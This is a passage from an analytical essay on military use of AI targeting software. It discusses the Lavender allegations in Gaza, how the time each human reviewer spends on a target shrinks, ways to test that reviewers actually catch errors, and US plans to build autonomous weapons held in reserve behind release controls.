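A government can also keep the rule and let the deliberation disappear, by buying software that produces more targets without hiring more officers to review them. Suppose ten officers each spend eight hours a day approving targets, 80 hours in all. If analysts send them 240 targets a day, each target gets 20 minutes. If software raises the number to 2,400, each gets two minutes, and at 14,400 each gets 20 seconds.

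The 2024 allegations about Lavender describe an army at the end of this process. The magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it even though a sample check had found it wrong in about one case in ten. By their account, officers who spent 20 seconds on a name did so mostly to check that the target was a man.

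The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The military was describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they did in certain weeks of the war. A database that scores people could also fit both descriptions of the system. Records of how long each officer looked at each file might settle the matter, but no outside body has published any.

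The Associated Press found in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI tools from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen almost 200-fold within months of the attack of 7 October 2023. Mother Jones reports that by the end of 2025 the military had used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets. Detection comes well before approval, and neither figure shows how many targets an officer reviewed or how long each review took.

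The haste appears to have been a choice. At ten minutes each, 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours to review, which twenty officers working 12 hours a day could finish in under four weeks. That is a long delay if the army wants to strike at once, and ten minutes may be too short to check an identity properly, but twenty officers is a small staff for an army that size. Deliberation shrank because commanders wanted targets quickly and were unwilling to assign enough officers to review them at that pace.

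Approval in name only may be the worst arrangement. The state still loses the 20 seconds that each approval takes, but catches few mistakes. An officer who signs off 1,000 strikes in a shift is also formally responsible for each of them, while the people who set the pace are not.

The rate at which officers reject targets is a rough test of their review. If software is wrong about 100 targets in 1,000 and officers reject only ten, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors. An army could test officers more directly by adding false targets to the queue, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. It could also cap the number of targets each officer reviews per shift. The Senate's proposed records of target selection would help investigators only if they also covered what the officer saw and for how long.

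Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum requires a signed explanation for each refusal, according to ExecutiveGov. That may be sensible for paperwork, but if an army applied the same rule to strikes, officers would have to justify refusing a target but not approving one, which would give them an incentive to approve.

### Keeping the capability in reserve

Some governments may try to avoid the choice by building weapons that can attack without approval, testing them and training people on them, but withholding the authority to use them. American rules already allow most of this. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, presenting the current directive to reporters in 2023, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive's two senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding, let officials approve building a weapon and later refuse to field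 it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or missions change substantially.

In a CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that American forces should start experimenting with autonomy now, in their own exercises, where mistakes do little harm, because "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They argue that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. But they also write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, so the American lag may be smaller than their warning suggests. The argument for exercises holds either way, because an army that has never tested such weapons can't know how often they hit the wrong target or how much time it loses to human approval.

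A reserve of weapons that could fight without human approval can help a state keep the rule by reducing the pressure to act early. Suppose a government puts the chance of a major war at 1% a month and needs a year to build such weapons. There is then an 11% chance that war comes before they are ready, so a cautious government will start early and may field them as soon as they work. If the weapons are already built and need only a change of settings to fight without approval, the government can wait until the enemy has actually automated. It can also use the reserve to threaten the enemy.

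The same readiness makes the rule easier to abandon. The American submarines of December 1941 were a reserve of this kind. The navy had the boats, the torpedoes and a plan, and only its orders prevented unrestricted attacks. Britain and the United States did not use the gas they held in reserve, but gas offered only a modest gain and was likely to bring retaliation in kind. Unrestricted submarine warfare offered a very large gain, and Japan, whose submarines concentrated on warships, could do far less to American trade in return. A state is likely to keep autonomous weapons in reserve where requiring human approval sacrifices little military advantage and the enemy could answer in kind. It is likely to use them early where they have to hunt for launchers behind enemy jamming, because requiring human approval may then prevent any attack.

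Organisations can add to the pressure to automate. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with new career paths for the weapons' operators. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. The command should start work by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Army is meant to field "autonomous fires" and other systems faster by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare began with $225 million, and for 2027 the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion, about 240 times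 as much.

"Autonomous" in these plans covers supply boats and scouting drones as well as weapons, and nothing in the announcements removes human approval. But a command with its own generals, budget and careers will have reasons to argue in a crisis that its weapons should do what they were built to do. Bondar and Mande also expect the present arrangement to change, with forces moving people "eventually onto the loop rather than in it".

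How well an autonomous mode held in reserve protects the rule depends on who can release it. If a drone crew can switch it on, the rule will last only until the fighting first goes badly. A government could let only its head release the mode, limit each release to one kind of target and one area, and make it expire after a few days unless somebody renews it. Since the 1960s, American nuclear weapons have carried electronic locks that open only with a code from higher authority, and an autonomous mode could have something similar. The code would have to reach the weapons before jamming began, so a government would be tempted to send it early. A frightened president could still open the lock, but that would require a decision to abandon the rule, rather than letting it weaken gradually.

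The United States has not published the conditions under which it would stop having people decide on the use of force. It says that people make these decisions, but it is funding weapons that could operate without human decisions, and the manual that discusses when this might change has not been released.
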